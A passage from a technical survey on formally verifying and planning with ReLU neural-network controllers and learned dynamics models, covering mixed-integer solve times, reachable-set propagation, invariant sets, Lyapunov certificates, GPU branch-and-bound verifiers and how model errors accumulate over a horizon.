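*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* also trained networks to imitate two chemical processes and used Gurobi 12 to find the inputs that maximised one output. Some of the networks were trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, called ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes many weights towards zero. These are the average times for five networks of each kind, with a limit of two hours:

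| Hidden layers of 30 neurons | Biomass gasification, no penalty | Biomass gasification, with penalty | CO₂ conversion, no penalty | CO₂ conversion, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22.5 s | 0.51 s | 28.6 s | 0.09 s |
| 6 | 2,301 s | 3.4 s | 729 s | 0.24 s |
| 8 | none solved | 19 s | one of five solved | 0.39 s |

All the networks in the last row have 240 hidden neurons. For gasification, the penalty hardly affected accuracy. The average error was 0.0012 with it and 0.0011 without it. The penalty also slowed the growth of solve time with depth. Between four and six layers, each extra layer multiplied the solve time for gasification by about ten without the penalty and by about 2.5 with it.

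Fewer regions cannot fully explain the shorter solve times. On the standard test function, the networks trained with the penalty had more regions than the others (8,560 on average, against 6,717) but took 10 seconds to solve instead of 147. The solver also has to rule out the patterns that never occur, which takes longer when the relaxations are loose.

Plate and colleagues' results on 1,080 networks support this explanation. A very weak penalty raised the share of stable neurons by 21 percentage points and cut the typical solve time to 28% of the original. A penalty 100 times stronger raised the share by only 12 points but cut the time to 11%. It also narrowed the distance between L and U to 5% of its original value, compared with 26% for the weak penalty.

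However, narrower limits alone do not always make solving much faster. Plate and colleagues also multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by a constant and divided its outgoing weights by the same constant, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Choosing these constants well cut the distance between L and U to 39% of its original value, but solve time fell only to 94%. Rescaling shrinks L, U and the neuron's true values by the same factor, so the relaxation is no tighter.

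Training can also make the problem harder. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which encourages the network to store information redundantly. At a rate of 10%, it quadrupled the number of regions and made the typical solve time almost six times longer. Training with a moderate ℓ1 penalty and without dropout can therefore make a controller much faster to verify, although a very strong penalty makes the network less accurate.

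### The pendulum timings

Akintunde and colleagues provide a rare set of measurements in which the horizon changes while the networks stay the same. These are the solve times for their tests of whether the pendulum's angle could still be at least ε:

| Steps | ε = π/70 | ε = π/100 | ε = π/200 | ε = π/500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s | 0.06 s |
| 2 | 0.26 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
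| 3 | 0.68 s | 1.20 s | 0.35 s | 0.34 s |
| 4 | 1.54 s | 2.17 s | 1.69 s | 1.46 s |
| 5 | 8.19 s | 8.26 s | 7.42 s | 3.01 s |
| 6 | 20.3 s | 16.9 s | 17.1 s | 18.4 s |
| 7 | 38.5 s | 32.5 s | 70.0 s | 29.1 s |
| 8 | 77.4 s | 83.3 s | 149.8 s | 99.8 s |

Solve time grew by an average factor of 2.8 to 3.1 per step as the horizon increased from one step to eight. Each step adds 246 binary variables, which would have multiplied the work by about 10⁷⁴ if the solver had tried every pattern. The actual growth is equivalent to adding one or two yes-or-no choices per step, and part of it comes from the larger relaxations. The times are also noisy. At seven steps, the four programs differ only in ε, but the slowest took 2.4 times as long as the fastest.

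Extrapolating at the same rates to 20 steps, or about 4,900 binary variables, gives a solve time between six months and three years. This estimate depends heavily on which part of the table we use. The growth rates between five and eight steps give a range from a week to almost four years. For ε = π/70, a power of T fits the times from four steps onwards at least as well as an exponential does, and would give about four hours at 20 steps. Eight horizons are too few to tell which kind of growth would continue.

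The absolute times are out of date. Akintunde and colleagues used Gurobi 7.5.1 on a desktop with 16 GB of memory, and their encoding used one large constant M for all neurons. A current solver with separate bounds for each neuron would probably be much faster, and tighter bounds might also reduce the growth per step. Grimstad and Andersson concluded in 2019 that the encoding was unsuitable for networks with thousands of hidden neurons. Unrolling small networks over several steps can produce a program of that size, and the pendulum program reaches it after nine steps.

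More recent timings cover longer horizons but a different kind of plant. Akinwande and colleagues ran two tools based on mixed-integer programming, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, on closed loops whose known equations the tools enclose between piecewise-linear bounds:

| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | 1.1 s | 0.7 s |
| ACC | 6 | 50 | 12 s | 111 s |
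| TORA | 4 | 20 | 562 s | 984 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 3,941 s | 16,348 s |

OvertPoly took over 300 times as long on the unicycle as on ACC, although the unicycle has the same horizon and fewer state variables. These results show that a horizon of 20 or 50 steps can be manageable. They do not show how a single exact program over two trained networks would scale, because the plants are not networks and the tools compute sets of reachable states step by step.

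### Why planning can look linear

In a study of planning with learned dynamics networks, solve time grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. This does not contradict the pendulum results, because the planning programs started from one known state, used different networks and had a one-hour time limit.

A known starting state leaves fewer of the early neurons unstable. In verification it would remove the need to search, because the controller determines the only possible trajectory. In planning the actions remain free and each step adds new actions to choose, so the later steps can still be hard, and the advantage of a low-dimensional initial set disappears as the horizon grows.

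A time limit can also hide rapid growth. If three programs need 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours, their recorded times under a one-hour limit are 30, 60 and 60 minutes. Even without a limit, slow exponential growth is hard to recognise over short horizons. At 7% per step, solve time roughly doubles between ten and 20 steps, as it would if it were proportional to the number of steps.

### What to report with a solve time

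The number of unstable neurons left after bound tightening is more informative than the total number, especially if the study reports it for each time step. The study should also report the size of the initial set along with the horizon, since a small set can make the first several steps easy.

Solve time also depends on whether the program is feasible. The solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds, sometimes by luck, but to prove that none exists it has to close every branch. The pendulum programs become infeasible at longer horizons, so their growth factor reflects both the longer horizon and the change from feasible to infeasible.

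For runs that reach the time limit, a study should report the remaining gap and the number of unsolved problems. The eight-layer CO₂ networks trained without a penalty averaged 6,716 seconds, but four of the five runs had stopped at the two-hour limit with an average gap of 44%. Total solve time should also include the time spent computing L and U, which can far exceed the time spent on the final problem.

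## Replacing one long program with several short ones

In the pendulum tests, each extra time step roughly tripled the solve time, so 20 one-step programs can be far quicker than one 20-step program. A modeller can use short programs to move a set of states forward one step at a time, or to prove a fact about a single step that then holds for all time. Moving sets forward can raise false alarms, while the one-step proof needs a certificate that may be hard to find.

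### Moving a box forward

As in the earlier reachability checks, two programs per state variable give a box that contains every state the loop can reach after one step. That box becomes the starting set for the next step. With n state variables and T steps, this takes 2nT programs, or 80 for a pendulum over 20 steps. Each program contains only one copy of the networks. If no box overlaps the unsafe set, the loop is safe up to step T.

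The weakness is that a box usually contains states that cannot occur. Suppose that a closed loop has two state variables and moves the state (x, y) to

(0.6x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.6y).

This turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin and brings it about 15% closer. If x and y both start between −1 and 1, the new x can reach 1.2, from (1, −1), and so can the new y, from (1, 1), so the box after one step runs from −1.2 to 1.2 in both directions. No single starting state leads to the corner (1.2, 1.2), but the next pair of programs includes it among the possible states, and the box grows to ±1.44. After ten steps it reaches ±6.2, although the true states all lie within ±0.2. This growth is called the wrapping effect.

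Suppose that values above 1.3 are unsafe. The boxes then give a false alarm at step 2, because the true values never exceed 1.2.

A polytope with well-chosen faces can help. In this example, adding limits on x + y and x − y makes the set after one step exact. But each extra face requires another program, and the right face directions depend on the loop. Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes also helped in preliminary trials by Sidrane and colleagues, but it multiplies the number of programs.

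### Alternating with longer programs

A two-step program keeps the link between x and y that the box discards. From the original square, it gives the exact range of ±0.72 after two steps. Restarting from a new box every two steps gives ±0.19 after ten steps.

The OVERT algorithm of Sidrane and colleagues alternates in this way. It might compute one-step boxes for steps 1 to 9, then solve a ten-step program from the initial set to get a tight box at step 10. The next cycle starts from that box. OVERT still needs the loose boxes in between because it uses their ranges to construct piecewise-linear bounds around the plant's known equations. Its final boxes therefore include some error from these bounds as well as from the restarts.

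The tests covered a pendulum, a car, a cart moved by a rotating weight (TORA) and an adaptive cruise control system (ACC), over 10 to 55 steps. For the pendulum, the task was to prove that the angle stays above a limit for 25 steps. One-step boxes were too loose to prove this for either of two controllers. Adding two ten-step programs and one five-step program for each limit was enough to prove it. For the larger controller, with 100 ReLUs, this raised the time from under four minutes to just under 12 minutes. In plots, the resulting boxes closely follow the region covered by a million simulated runs. The gain was smaller for TORA and the car, partly because the multi-step programs had to restart after five steps to stay manageable.

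Sidrane and colleagues also tried the direct approach. For each time step, they solved one program that covered all the steps up to that point and checked only whether the state could violate the property.

| Problem | Controller ReLUs | Steps | Alternating boxes | Direct check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50 | 25 | 99 s | 77 s |
| TORA, small | 75 | 15 | 232 s | 79 s |
| TORA, large | 300 | 15 | over 18 hours | under 9 minutes |

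The direct check was faster each time, even though its longest programs covered the full horizon. Finding the exact limits of every state variable can evidently be harder than answering one yes-or-no question, so long programs are not always worth replacing. Sidrane and colleagues recommend the direct check unless the modeller needs the sets. Sets are useful when the modeller has several questions to answer. For the car, the boxes never overlapped the goal, which proved that no trajectory reaches it within ten steps.

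### Polyhedral enclosures

The OvertPoly tool from *Polyhedral Enclosures* bounds products such as speed × cos(angle) without OVERT's logarithms and exponentials. It lays a grid over the two variables, computes upper and lower bounds on the product at each grid point, and divides the grid into triangles. Binary variables select the triangle containing the current state, and the product must lie between the bounds interpolated from that triangle's corners.

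OvertPoly also leaves out the parts of the model that a given state variable does not depend on. In the cruise control problem, each variable's update depends on only two or three of the six state variables, and leaving out the others cut the time from 186 seconds to 12.

The study compares the final sets with those from OVERTVerify, the software version of OVERT, and CORA, which propagates sets without integer programming. These are the volumes of the sets at the last step, which are comparable only within a row:

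| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.0527 | 0.0524 | 1.84 |
| ACC | 0.0134 | 0.0132 | 684,160 |
| TORA | 0.666 | 0.643 | 603 |
| Unicycle | 0.0000156 | 0.0000098 | crashed |

The two mixed-integer tools used one-step boxes for the first three problems and five consecutive ten-step programs for the unicycle. CORA ran at the lowest precision that could verify each property, which partly explains its large sets. It still verified ACC because that property involves only some of the state variables, but it could not verify TORA. The ACC verification took under five seconds.

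The trade-off is clearer with longer programs. On a simplified aircraft with six state variables, OVERTVerify took more than three hours once its programs covered three steps. OvertPoly stayed under three hours even at 20 steps, but its sets were then several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's.

The controller can affect running time more than the choice of tool does. When the researchers retrained the TORA controller with the same layer sizes, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2 seconds.

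### Exact sets that grow

A hybrid zonotope avoids the enclosure error by storing the reachable set exactly. It consists of all points of the form

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …,

where each ξ can be any number from −1 to 1, each b is either −1 or 1, and linear equations connect them. The fixed vectors g and h are called continuous and binary generators. Each permitted choice of the b values gives one convex piece, so the whole set can be nonconvex.

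The set for the next step keeps all the old ξ and b values and adds new ones, so it preserves the link between the current state and earlier ones. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* proves that, for a linear plant, each step adds a full set of the controller's generators, including one binary generator per ReLU. If the plant were a dynamics network, its ReLUs would add generators at the same rate.

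The paper's example is a plant whose state is its position and velocity, steered by a controller with 12 ReLUs. After five steps the set has 60 binary generators, which give about 10¹⁸ combinations of b values, but only eight combinations satisfy the constraints. Each of the eight gives one piece of the set and corresponds to one sequence of linear control laws. The pieces also divide the initial set according to which sequence each starting state will follow. All trajectories end in the goal square at step 5.

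A hybrid zonotope stores the long program in a reusable form, but checking that the set lies inside the goal still requires solving a mixed-integer program with all 60 binary variables.

### Proving that a set is invariant

The rotating example also allows a proof that covers all future steps. Two steps take the square of ±1 into the smaller square of ±0.72, so every trajectory is back inside the original square after any even number of steps. In between, it stays within ±1.2. Checking two steps therefore proves that values above 1.3 never occur.

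The simplest proof of this kind uses a single step. Suppose that a candidate set S is a polytope with faces cᵢ·x ≤ dᵢ. For each face, the modeller solves:

maximise cᵢ·x⁺

subject to

x in S

u = π(x)

x⁺ = f(x, u).

If no maximum exceeds its dᵢ, no step leaves S, so S is invariant. If S also contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones, the loop is safe forever. Each program contains one copy of each network, whatever the horizon. But S is often much larger than the initial set, so more neurons may be unstable than in the first step of an unrolled program.

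If a maximum is too large, the solver returns a state from which the loop leaves S, and the modeller can use this counterexample to revise the candidate. In the rotating example, suppose the first candidate is the square |x| ≤ 1, |y| ≤ 1. The solver finds that (1, −1) moves to (1.2, 0), which is outside the square. The modeller then cuts off the corners by adding the condition |x| + |y| ≤ 1.5. After one step from any remaining state, |x| and |y| are at most 0.9 and their sum is at most 1.2, so the revised set is invariant. It can be used to prove safety if no initial state lies in the corners that were cut off.

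A certificate may not exist in the chosen form. In the same example, no box of any size is invariant, although every trajectory converges to the origin, so a search limited to boxes would never succeed. Each side of the new box is 0.6 times the sum of the two old sides, but invariance requires each new side to be no longer than the shorter old side, which is at most half the sum.

### Lyapunov functions

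An invariant set shows that the state stays within limits, but not that it settles at the goal. A Lyapunov function V can show this. It is zero at the goal state, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. To test a candidate V on a region D, the modeller solves:

maximise V(x⁺) − 0.99V(x)

subject to

x in D

u = π(x)

x⁺ = f(x, u).

If the maximum is zero, V falls by at least 1% at every step that starts in D. If it is positive, the solver returns a state where V does not fall by that much. When V is a ReLU network or another piecewise-linear function, the problem is a mixed-integer linear program with two copies of V, one for x and one for x⁺.

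In the rotating example, V = |x| + |y| fails because it rises from 1 to 1.2 when the state moves from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.6). Using x² + y² works because each step multiplies it by 0.72, but it makes the objective quadratic and nonconvex, which is usually harder to solve. The largest of |x|, |y| and (|x| + |y|)/1.5 also works, and it is piecewise linear and falls by at least 10% per step.

A decrease in V throughout D is not enough to prove stability on all of D, because the state may leave D and reach places where nobody has checked V. For example, if V = x² + y² and D is the square −1 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, the step from (1, −1) to (1.2, 0) reduces V from 2 to 1.44 but leaves the square. The usual remedy is to claim stability only on a region V(x) ≤ r that fits inside D. Here that region can be the disc x² + y² ≤ 1, which no trajectory leaves.

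A learning program can also propose the candidates. It fits V to a collection of sample states, the solver looks for a state where V fails, and the program adds that state to the collection and fits V again. Schwan and colleagues point out that this loop can take a lot of computation and is not guaranteed to converge. If it ends without a certificate, the controller may still be stable, because the modeller may have chosen the wrong form for V or stopped the loop too early.

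### Borrowing a certificate from another controller

Schwan and colleagues avoid the search by comparing the network with a controller already known to be stable. Engineers often train a network to imitate model predictive control because the network runs much faster. In one test, a network controller took at most 27.5 microseconds per action on a cheap microcontroller. The comparison can then extend the original controller's stability proof to the network that imitates it.

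One method uses an original controller that tolerates errors in its actions up to a known size. A mixed-integer linear program finds the largest difference between the original controller's action and the network's over all permitted states. The original controller solves an optimisation problem, so the program encodes the conditions for an optimal solution to that problem, using a binary variable for each inequality.

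The test case was a voltage converter with two state variables (current and voltage) and one input. The original controller tolerated errors of up to 0.1. The network, with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, differed from it by at most 0.073. Because this is below 0.1, the network is proven to respect the limits and bring the converter into a small region around its target.

The other method uses the original controller's optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. This is the total cost that model predictive control predicts from a given state, and it falls at every step when the original controller acts. The program checks whether it still falls when the network acts. This requires a nonconvex quadratic objective, but the method can tolerate much larger differences between the two controllers' actions. It proved the stability of another converter controller whose actions differed from the original's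 by up to 0.24. One of that controller's layers solves a small optimisation problem, so it was not a plain ReLU network.

On a second plant with two state variables, Schwan and colleagues compared this check with an earlier method that requires the network to imitate the original very closely. None of the networks they trained met the earlier method's requirements for convergence to the goal. This check succeeded for most of them, including some very small ones, but failed for networks with a single hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons. They attribute these failures to chance in training.

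Solve times grew exponentially with the number of layers and with the number of neurons per layer. Both plants were known linear systems, so no dynamics network added to the solve times.

### Invariant sets for planning

Planning has no fixed controller, so the modeller needs a control invariant set. From every state in such a set, some permitted action keeps the next state in the set.

The small plant from the earlier sections, x⁺ = 2·ReLU(x + u + 0.5) − 0.5, shows how a planner that looks only one step ahead can reach a state where its program has no solution. Suppose the action u is limited to ±0.25 and the state must not exceed 1. From a positive state, the strongest corrective action, −0.25, gives x⁺ = 2x. At 0.4, the program has a solution because the next state can be 0.8. From 0.8, the lowest possible next state is 1.6, so the program has no solution. A controller is recursively feasible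 if a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next.

Li and colleagues compute control invariant sets for ReLU dynamics networks by starting with all the safe states and removing those from which they find no action that leads back into the set. They repeat this until the set stops changing, because some of the remaining states may have depended on the removed ones. In the example, the upper limit would fall from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and never reach the correct value of 0.

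Dividing the state space into finitely many boxes and removing whole boxes ensures that the process always ends. With boxes of width 0.1, the limit falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and then stops changing.

Every state must have a suitable action, but a single feasibility program can only find one state and one action. Li and colleagues look for one action that works for a whole box. They first use interval propagation to discard boxes from which no action can lead back into the set, then use a mixed-integer program to search for an action for each remaining box. If the program finds none, they split the box in two and try again, until the pieces reach a chosen minimum size.

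This makes the answer conservative. If two safe states in the same box need different actions, the method removes both. With a coarse grid, it may remove every state. A finer grid keeps more states but can need far more boxes.

Once the set is available, the planner constrains its predicted states to stay inside it. A feasible plan always exists because every state in the set has an action that leads to another state in the set. The offline calculation also provides actions for a warm start. Unlike MIND-SIS, the method does not need a safety index formula, and it allows plans of more than one step. Li and colleagues tested it on simulated lane keeping and report that the planner always had a feasible action and was fast enough for real-time use. As with MIND-SIS, the guarantee covers only the dynamics network.

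## Branch-and-bound solvers built for neural networks

A general MILP solver works from a list of inequalities and doesn't exploit the networks' layered structure. Specialised solvers also use branch-and-bound, but they bound each branch by propagating limits through the networks. They can handle much larger networks, though some don't prove that their solutions are optimal.

### What happens at each node

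At each node of the search tree, a general MILP solver solves the LP relaxation. It may also add cutting planes (inequalities that remove only fractional solutions) and look for a better incumbent. Each linear program covers every neuron at every time step. According to Shen and colleagues, such solvers run little of this work in parallel and make poor use of GPUs.

Solvers built for neural networks replace the linear program with linear bound propagation, which consists mostly of matrix multiplications that a GPU can run for many branches at once. The bounds are usually looser, so the search needs more branches, but each branch takes far less time. The best-known such solver, α,β-CROWN, extends α-CROWN with multipliers β that account for the branching decisions.

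A small example shows how a multiplier works. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1, and a branching decision implies that x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. We want a lower limit on x₁ + 2x₂. Ignoring the branching decision gives −3. For any β ≥ 0, the minimum of

x₁ + 2x₂ + β(1 − x₁ − x₂)

over the square is also a valid limit, because the added term is never positive when the constraint holds. This minimum equals β − |1 − β| − |2 − β|. As a function of β it consists of straight pieces, so its maximum is at a kink. At β = 1 it is 0, and at β = 2 it is 1, which is the exact answer.

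*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses this calculation to tighten the limits on neurons throughout the network during the search. When there are several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Its GPU routine took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi, even when limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds, over 880 times as long, for similar accuracy. The paper also describes a quicker method that only shrinks the input box. In the example, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 forces both inputs to be at least 0, which gives a looser limit of 0 instead of 1, but the solver can use the same smaller box for every neuron.

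### Splitting on signs or on ranges

Specialised solvers can branch on a ReLU's sign, as a MILP solver does, or split an input's range in half. The inputs are the starting state's variables in verification and the actions in planning.

Sign splitting is complete, meaning that with enough time it always gives a definite answer, because the number of on/off patterns is finite and fixing every unstable neuron leaves only a linear program. The solver must then solve that linear program exactly or optimise the multipliers fully.

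Range splitting tightens the bounds because smaller boxes leave fewer neurons unstable. The search eventually proves any property that holds with some margin, but it may never end if the true maximum equals the limit exactly. In the small closed loop from the earlier sections, the next state never exceeds 0.5. For positive starting states in a box of width w, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 0.5 + 2w. If the solver keeps halving the boxes, proving that the next state is at most 0.51 takes 256 boxes between 0 and 1, and no number of boxes proves that it is at most 0.5.

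Whether it is better to split input ranges or ReLUs usually depends on the number of inputs. A pendulum has two state variables whatever the horizon, while the number of ReLUs grows with every step. Splitting input ranges therefore suits verification of systems with few states, although longer horizons loosen the bounds and require smaller boxes. In planning, the number of inputs grows with the horizon. A robot with two controls has 40 inputs over 20 steps, so halving every range once would give about 10¹² boxes.

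### How BaB-ND plans

BaB-ND, a planner by Shen and colleagues, splits action ranges but doesn't try to cover them all. It repeats three steps on a batch of boxes, each containing a range for every action in the plan.

The planner first chooses which boxes to split, taking some because they contain the best plans so far and drawing the rest at random, favouring those with low estimated bounds on the cost. It halves each chosen box along one action dimension, preferring dimensions with a wide range and those where most of the best sampled plans lie in the same half. A good split leaves one promising half and one that the planner can soon discard.

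The planner then searches the new boxes with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best and concentrates the next samples around them. The planner also estimates a lower bound on the cost in each box and discards the box if the bound exceeds the cost of the best plan found.

BaB-ND computes its lower bounds with a modified version of CROWN, because ordinary CROWN bounds become too loose over a long horizon to discard anything. It stops the propagation at an intermediate layer and takes that layer's limits from the sampled plans. If a neuron's pre-activation ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 in the samples, the planner uses those limits even if another plan in the box would give −0.5.

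These limits, like the constants Liu and colleagues take from training data, are not valid bounds, so BaB-ND may discard the box that contains the best plan. None of its reported runs proves optimality, even when no boxes remain. The predicted cost of the plan it returns is still correct for the dynamics network.

### Tasks and results for BaB-ND

Shen and colleagues tested four tasks in simulation and on a real robot: pushing a T-shaped object around obstacles, joining two L-shaped objects into a rectangle, threading a rope into a slot, and moving one object out of a cluster. The last task uses a graph neural network, which models interactions between pairs of objects. The standard pushing model has four hidden layers with 768 ReLUs in total, so an exact mixed-integer program for 20 steps could need 15,360 binary variables.

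The comparison of BaB-ND with a MILP solver left out the obstacles and counted only the cost at the end of the plan. It covered 36 combinations of model size and horizon, with a limit of 300 seconds. The MILP solver found and proved the optimum in six cases, found a worse plan in three and no plan in the other 27. BaB-ND handled models with over 500,000 parameters and horizons of 20 steps.

The six cases were very small. Their parameter counts match networks with 24, 48 and 96 ReLUs, and the horizons were one, three or five steps, so no program had more than about 144 binary variables. Akintunde and colleagues solved pendulum programs with many more, which suggests that the number of binary variables was not the only difficulty. BaB-ND matched the optimal cost to four decimal places in all six cases, but so did CEM alone and MPPI, the sampling method that Liu and colleagues also used as a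 baseline.

Larger problems with obstacles showed a difference between the planners. The costs below are averages, with settings chosen to give all the methods similar running times on the largest problems:

| Parameters | Steps | MPPI | CEM | BaB-ND | Saving over CEM | Saving without obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134,200 | 15 | 47.4 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| 134,200 | 20 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 3.1% | 1.1% |
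| 530,200 | 15 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 530,200 | 20 | 45.6 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 10.7% | 1.2% |

Obstacles create separate routes, and a sampling method can settle on the wrong one. Without obstacles, BaB-ND's extra search gained little. On small problems, BaB-ND was also slower than plain sampling because of its overhead. On the rope task, its plans scored about the same in simulation as those from CEM and MPPI.

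Replacing the planner's estimated bounds with zero raised the average cost by about 1% on the pushing task and 8% on the sorting task. Much of the planner's benefit on the pushing task therefore comes from splitting the action ranges and sampling within them.

The bounds also discard less of the search space as the number of inputs grows. On an artificial cost function with many local optima, BaB-ND discarded 85% of the space with 50 inputs but only 1% with 300. It still came within 1.8 of the optimum at that size, while the better of CEM and MPPI missed it by 92.

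### Cuts from discarded branches

GCP-CROWN, a 2022 method, brought cutting planes to GPU-based verifiers. It gives the mixed-integer encoding to a MILP solver, collects the cuts the solver generates, and applies them in bound propagation on a GPU, using one multiplier per cut. This works well for small networks, but for large ones the solver may not produce any cuts before time runs out.

Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, get cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, uses the branches that the verifier has already proved safe. Suppose it has proved the property for every input that turns neurons 1 and 3 off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, so

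s₁ + s₃ ≥ 1.

Unlike an ordinary cut, this can exclude true trajectories of the networks, but only ones already proved safe.

This cut has no effect in the same search tree, because every remaining branch already satisfies it by having either neuron 1 on, or neuron 1 off and neuron 3 on. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut. It drops the branching decisions that contributed least to the bound and checks whether the proof still works. If turning neuron 3 off is enough alone, the cut becomes s₃ = 1, which also removes cases from the branches where neuron 1 is on. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, because a cut found in one tree is valid in all of them.

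The tests used image classifiers, with these numbers of properties proved:

| Benchmark | No cuts | MILP solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
| cifar100-tinyimagenet-2022 | 69 | 69 | 72 | 94 |
| cifar100-2024 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

On the larger networks, which have 14 to 32 million parameters, the MILP solver's cuts did not help, but the inferred cuts added a few proofs. On the smaller oval22 networks, the basic version of BICCOS proved only 22 properties, so the MILP solver's cuts were more useful there. An unrolled program over small networks may be closer to oval22 than to the larger benchmarks, but the study did not test closed loops.

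### Tests on control problems

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues tested their clipping method on conditions for Lyapunov functions of neural controllers. On the lsnc benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 40 properties with or without clipping. The strongest version of clipping cut the number of branches from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each branch took longer. Clipping helped more with a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, where the proof took 22 hours and 1.1 billion branches, while the verifier without clipping had not finished after three days. For a larger region of starting states, the proof took 29 hours.

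*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents Cersyve-9, a set of nine control tasks that includes trained dynamics networks. The tasks have two to six state variables. A value network V marks a state x as safe when V(x) ≤ 0, and the verifier must prove that these states satisfy the safety limits and form an invariant set. Yang and colleagues combine the value network, controller and dynamics into one network so that an ordinary verifier can check both conditions.

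One group used a MILP solver with CROWN bounds. Citing a 2021 study, they say more advanced verifiers do worse on problems as small as theirs. MILP verification could still take over two hours for a small value network with four state variables, so they trained the networks to have fewer linear pieces.

More recent results suggest that specialised verifiers can also handle these tasks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck each solved all 12 problems in the Cersyve benchmark. Six of the 12 properties held. The rules allow six hours per benchmark, which averages 30 minutes per problem for Cersyve. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck also solved all 80 problems from a ReLU version of lsnc, while the next best tool solved nine, all by finding counterexamples.

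These results don't show whether specialised verifiers are faster than a MILP solver on small loops. The competition did not include a plain MILP solver, and α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer formulation for some smaller networks.

They also provide little evidence about long horizons with two trained networks. The Cersyve conditions cover a single step, and most of the controllers are linear with limits on the action. The exception is a robot dog with a neural controller, but one network models both the controller and the robot.

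### Where a MILP solver still has the advantage

For small networks, a MILP solver's tighter relaxations and cuts can outweigh a GPU's speed. Bound propagation can still help by supplying the big-M constants.

General constraints are also easier to add to a mixed-integer program. A limit on the total torque over ten steps is one more inequality, and a rule such as "pass the first gate or the second" takes one or two binary variables. BaB-ND adds large penalties for obstacles to its objective, so its plans avoid them only if the search finds a route without a penalty. But specialised verifiers are becoming more flexible. The competition's new input format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe several networks at once, and Ladner and colleagues report that tool developers could handle most of the benchmarks written in it.

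In planning, a MILP solver can also prove that a plan is optimal. On the six small pushing problems, CEM, MPPI and BaB-ND found plans with the same cost, but only the MILP solver proved that no better plan existed.

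## Ways the guarantee can fail

When a solver reports that no unsafe trajectory exists, the result applies only to the mixed-integer program it solved. The real system can still fail if the dynamics network differs from the plant, if a big-M constant is too small, or if the solver makes a numerical error. It can also fail at times or in states that the program does not cover.

### How one-step errors accumulate

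If the dynamics network's prediction of the next state is never off by more than ε, the plant is within ε of the predicted state after one step. The second step adds a new error of up to ε and carries the old error forward, because the plant and the model now start from different states.

The Lipschitz constant K of the closed-loop map F(x) = f(x, π(x)) limits how much the old error can grow. It is a number such that F never takes two states to points more than K times as far apart as the states were. If the plant is at x, the model is at x̂ and the distance between them is e, then the plant's next state is within ε of F(x), and F(x) is within Ke of the model's next state, F(x̂). The new distance is therefore at most ε + Ke. Starting from e = 0 and repeating this T times gives a bound of

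ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(T−1)).

| K | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4ε | 4.5ε | 4.9ε |
| 1 | 5ε | 10ε | 20ε |
| 1.2 | 7.4ε | 26ε | 187ε |
| 2 | 31ε | 1,023ε | 1,048,575ε |

If K is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − K) over any horizon, but if K is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the horizon.

The actual error can come close to this bound. The small closed loop from the earlier sections maps a state x between −0.5 and 0 to 2x + 0.5, so K = 2. A model that starts at −0.5 stays there forever. Suppose the real plant ends each step 0.001 higher than predicted. Its state is −0.499 after one step, −0.497 after two, 0.011 after nine and 0.501 after ten. The error after ten steps is therefore 1.001, close to the bound of 1.023. A correct proof that the model stays at −0.5 would be useless for this plant.

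K also depends on how we measure distance. The rotating example in the section on short programs, which moves (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.6y, 0.6x + 0.6y), has K = 0.85 in straight-line distance, so errors never exceed 6.6ε. If we measure distance by the larger of the two coordinates, K is 1.2 and the bound grows without limit. A network can learn a suitable distance. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) describes training one network as the controller and another to define the distance, and proves that the closed loop for an inverted pendulum is contracting, meaning its trajectories draw together. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses bound propagation for the same purpose.

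### Adding the error to the program

The formula is often pessimistic because it applies the steepest slope at every step. A tighter method puts the error into the program as a disturbance:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) + dₜ, with −ε ≤ dₜ ≤ ε.

If the small loop starts between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.001, this program shows that every later state lies between 0.499 and 0.501. The formula would allow an error of 1.023 after ten steps.

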